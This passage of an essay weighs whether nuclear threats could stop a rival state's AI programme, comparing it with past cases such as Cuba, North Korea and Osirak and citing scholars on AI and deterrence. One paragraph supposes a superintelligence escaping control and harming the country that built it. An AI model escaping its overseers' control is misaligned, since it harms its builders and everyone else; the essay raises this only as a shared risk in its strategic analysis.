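The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose ideas Hendrycks and colleagues mention, suggested in the late 1940s that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. No government adopted the idea. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate against China's nuclear programme. The Soviet government showed no interest, and China tested a bomb the following year. The Soviet Union did threaten China's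 nuclear sites in 1969, but its demand was for border talks, and China went on testing.

North Korea is the closest modern case. In August 2017 President Trump said that further North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". Less than four weeks later, North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb. It suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018, but said that it had finished the necessary work, and it kept its weapons. Trump's warning referred to threats against the United States rather than to the weapons programme itself, so the case is an imperfect test of whether such a warning can stop a programme. More broadly, James Fearon sees no sign that the huge American advantage in nuclear weapons helped the United States make North Korea stop developing its own (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence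 Race and International Security*, 2025).

The Soviet withdrawal from Cuba in 1962 is a poor precedent for nuclear threats against AI development. The missiles were finished weapons, which American aircraft could photograph and Soviet ships could carry home. The Soviet Union kept the knowledge and factories to make more. A government that shut down an AI project would still have its researchers and could keep copies of its models on ordinary storage devices.

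Pressure that did not rely on nuclear threats has worked better. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to end nuclear weapons programmes by threatening to reduce its cooperation and protection. Both depended on American help for their defence, whereas China and the United States do not depend on each other in this way. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria does not seem to have rebuilt it. But after Israel struck Iraq's Osirak reactor, Iraq pursued a larger secret programme until the 1991 war and UN inspections ended it. Both Israeli strikes were surprise attacks rather than attempts to persuade.

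### Where the analogy breaks

The same AI may help design medicines, run businesses and plan attacks, whereas a nuclear programme produces weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that this mixture of civilian and military uses makes AI unusually hard to control by treaty, because checking compliance would expose economic and military secrets. The mixture would also make a threat harder to obey, because a government told to give up AI would lose much more than a weapon, which raises its critical risk. The US government would also have to restrain private companies, which do not take orders from it as an army does.

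The danger may also be shared, because a superintelligence that escaped control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. This gives the two sides a common interest that was missing from most of the earlier crises. Pakistan, for example, did not fear that Indian bombers would turn on India. A leader who accepts the danger may welcome a joint halt, but threats could make one harder to arrange if they make it humiliating to agree.

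The largest difference from past cases is that AI might weaken nuclear retaliation itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on advanced AI, argues that superintelligent systems could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to an essay in Lawfare. NATO's and Pakistan's nuclear threats were meant to stop armies, whose advance would not by itself make missiles or submarines elsewhere useless.

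Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that this would be easy. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they described three ways to defeat retaliation: destroying all the weapons at once, cutting the communications that control them, or intercepting the missiles. The attacker would need to be nearly certain of success without rehearsing against the real target, because one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could use decoys, jam sensors and move its launchers more often.

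Fearon agrees and adds that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle nuclear weapons into the shielded country or hide them in the sea. AI would also help the state trying to preserve its deterrent, for example by creating more convincing decoys. These are strong reasons to doubt that nuclear deterrence would end suddenly, though they are partly guesses about systems that do not yet exist. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that rapid progress could outpace a rival's countermeasures. A rival might also not notice some advances, such as better analysis of satellite images.

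A government would have trouble making a nuclear threat work whichever view was right. If Fearon is right, it could still defend its independence with the nuclear weapons it already has, as North Korea does, so its survival would be in much less danger. That weakens the best reason for believing its threat. If Aschenbrenner is right, its survival would be at stake, but the threat would become less effective as the rival's AI improved. In the earlier example, suppose AI defences cut the leader's expected loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 100. The leader's critical risk would rise from about 5 percent to 50/150, or 33 percent, even if it stood to gain only 50.

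The threatener would therefore have the most leverage early, when its weapons still worked but the evidence of danger was weakest. Waiting for better evidence could mean waiting until the threat no longer mattered, which gives the threatener an incentive to attack early, and perhaps by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.
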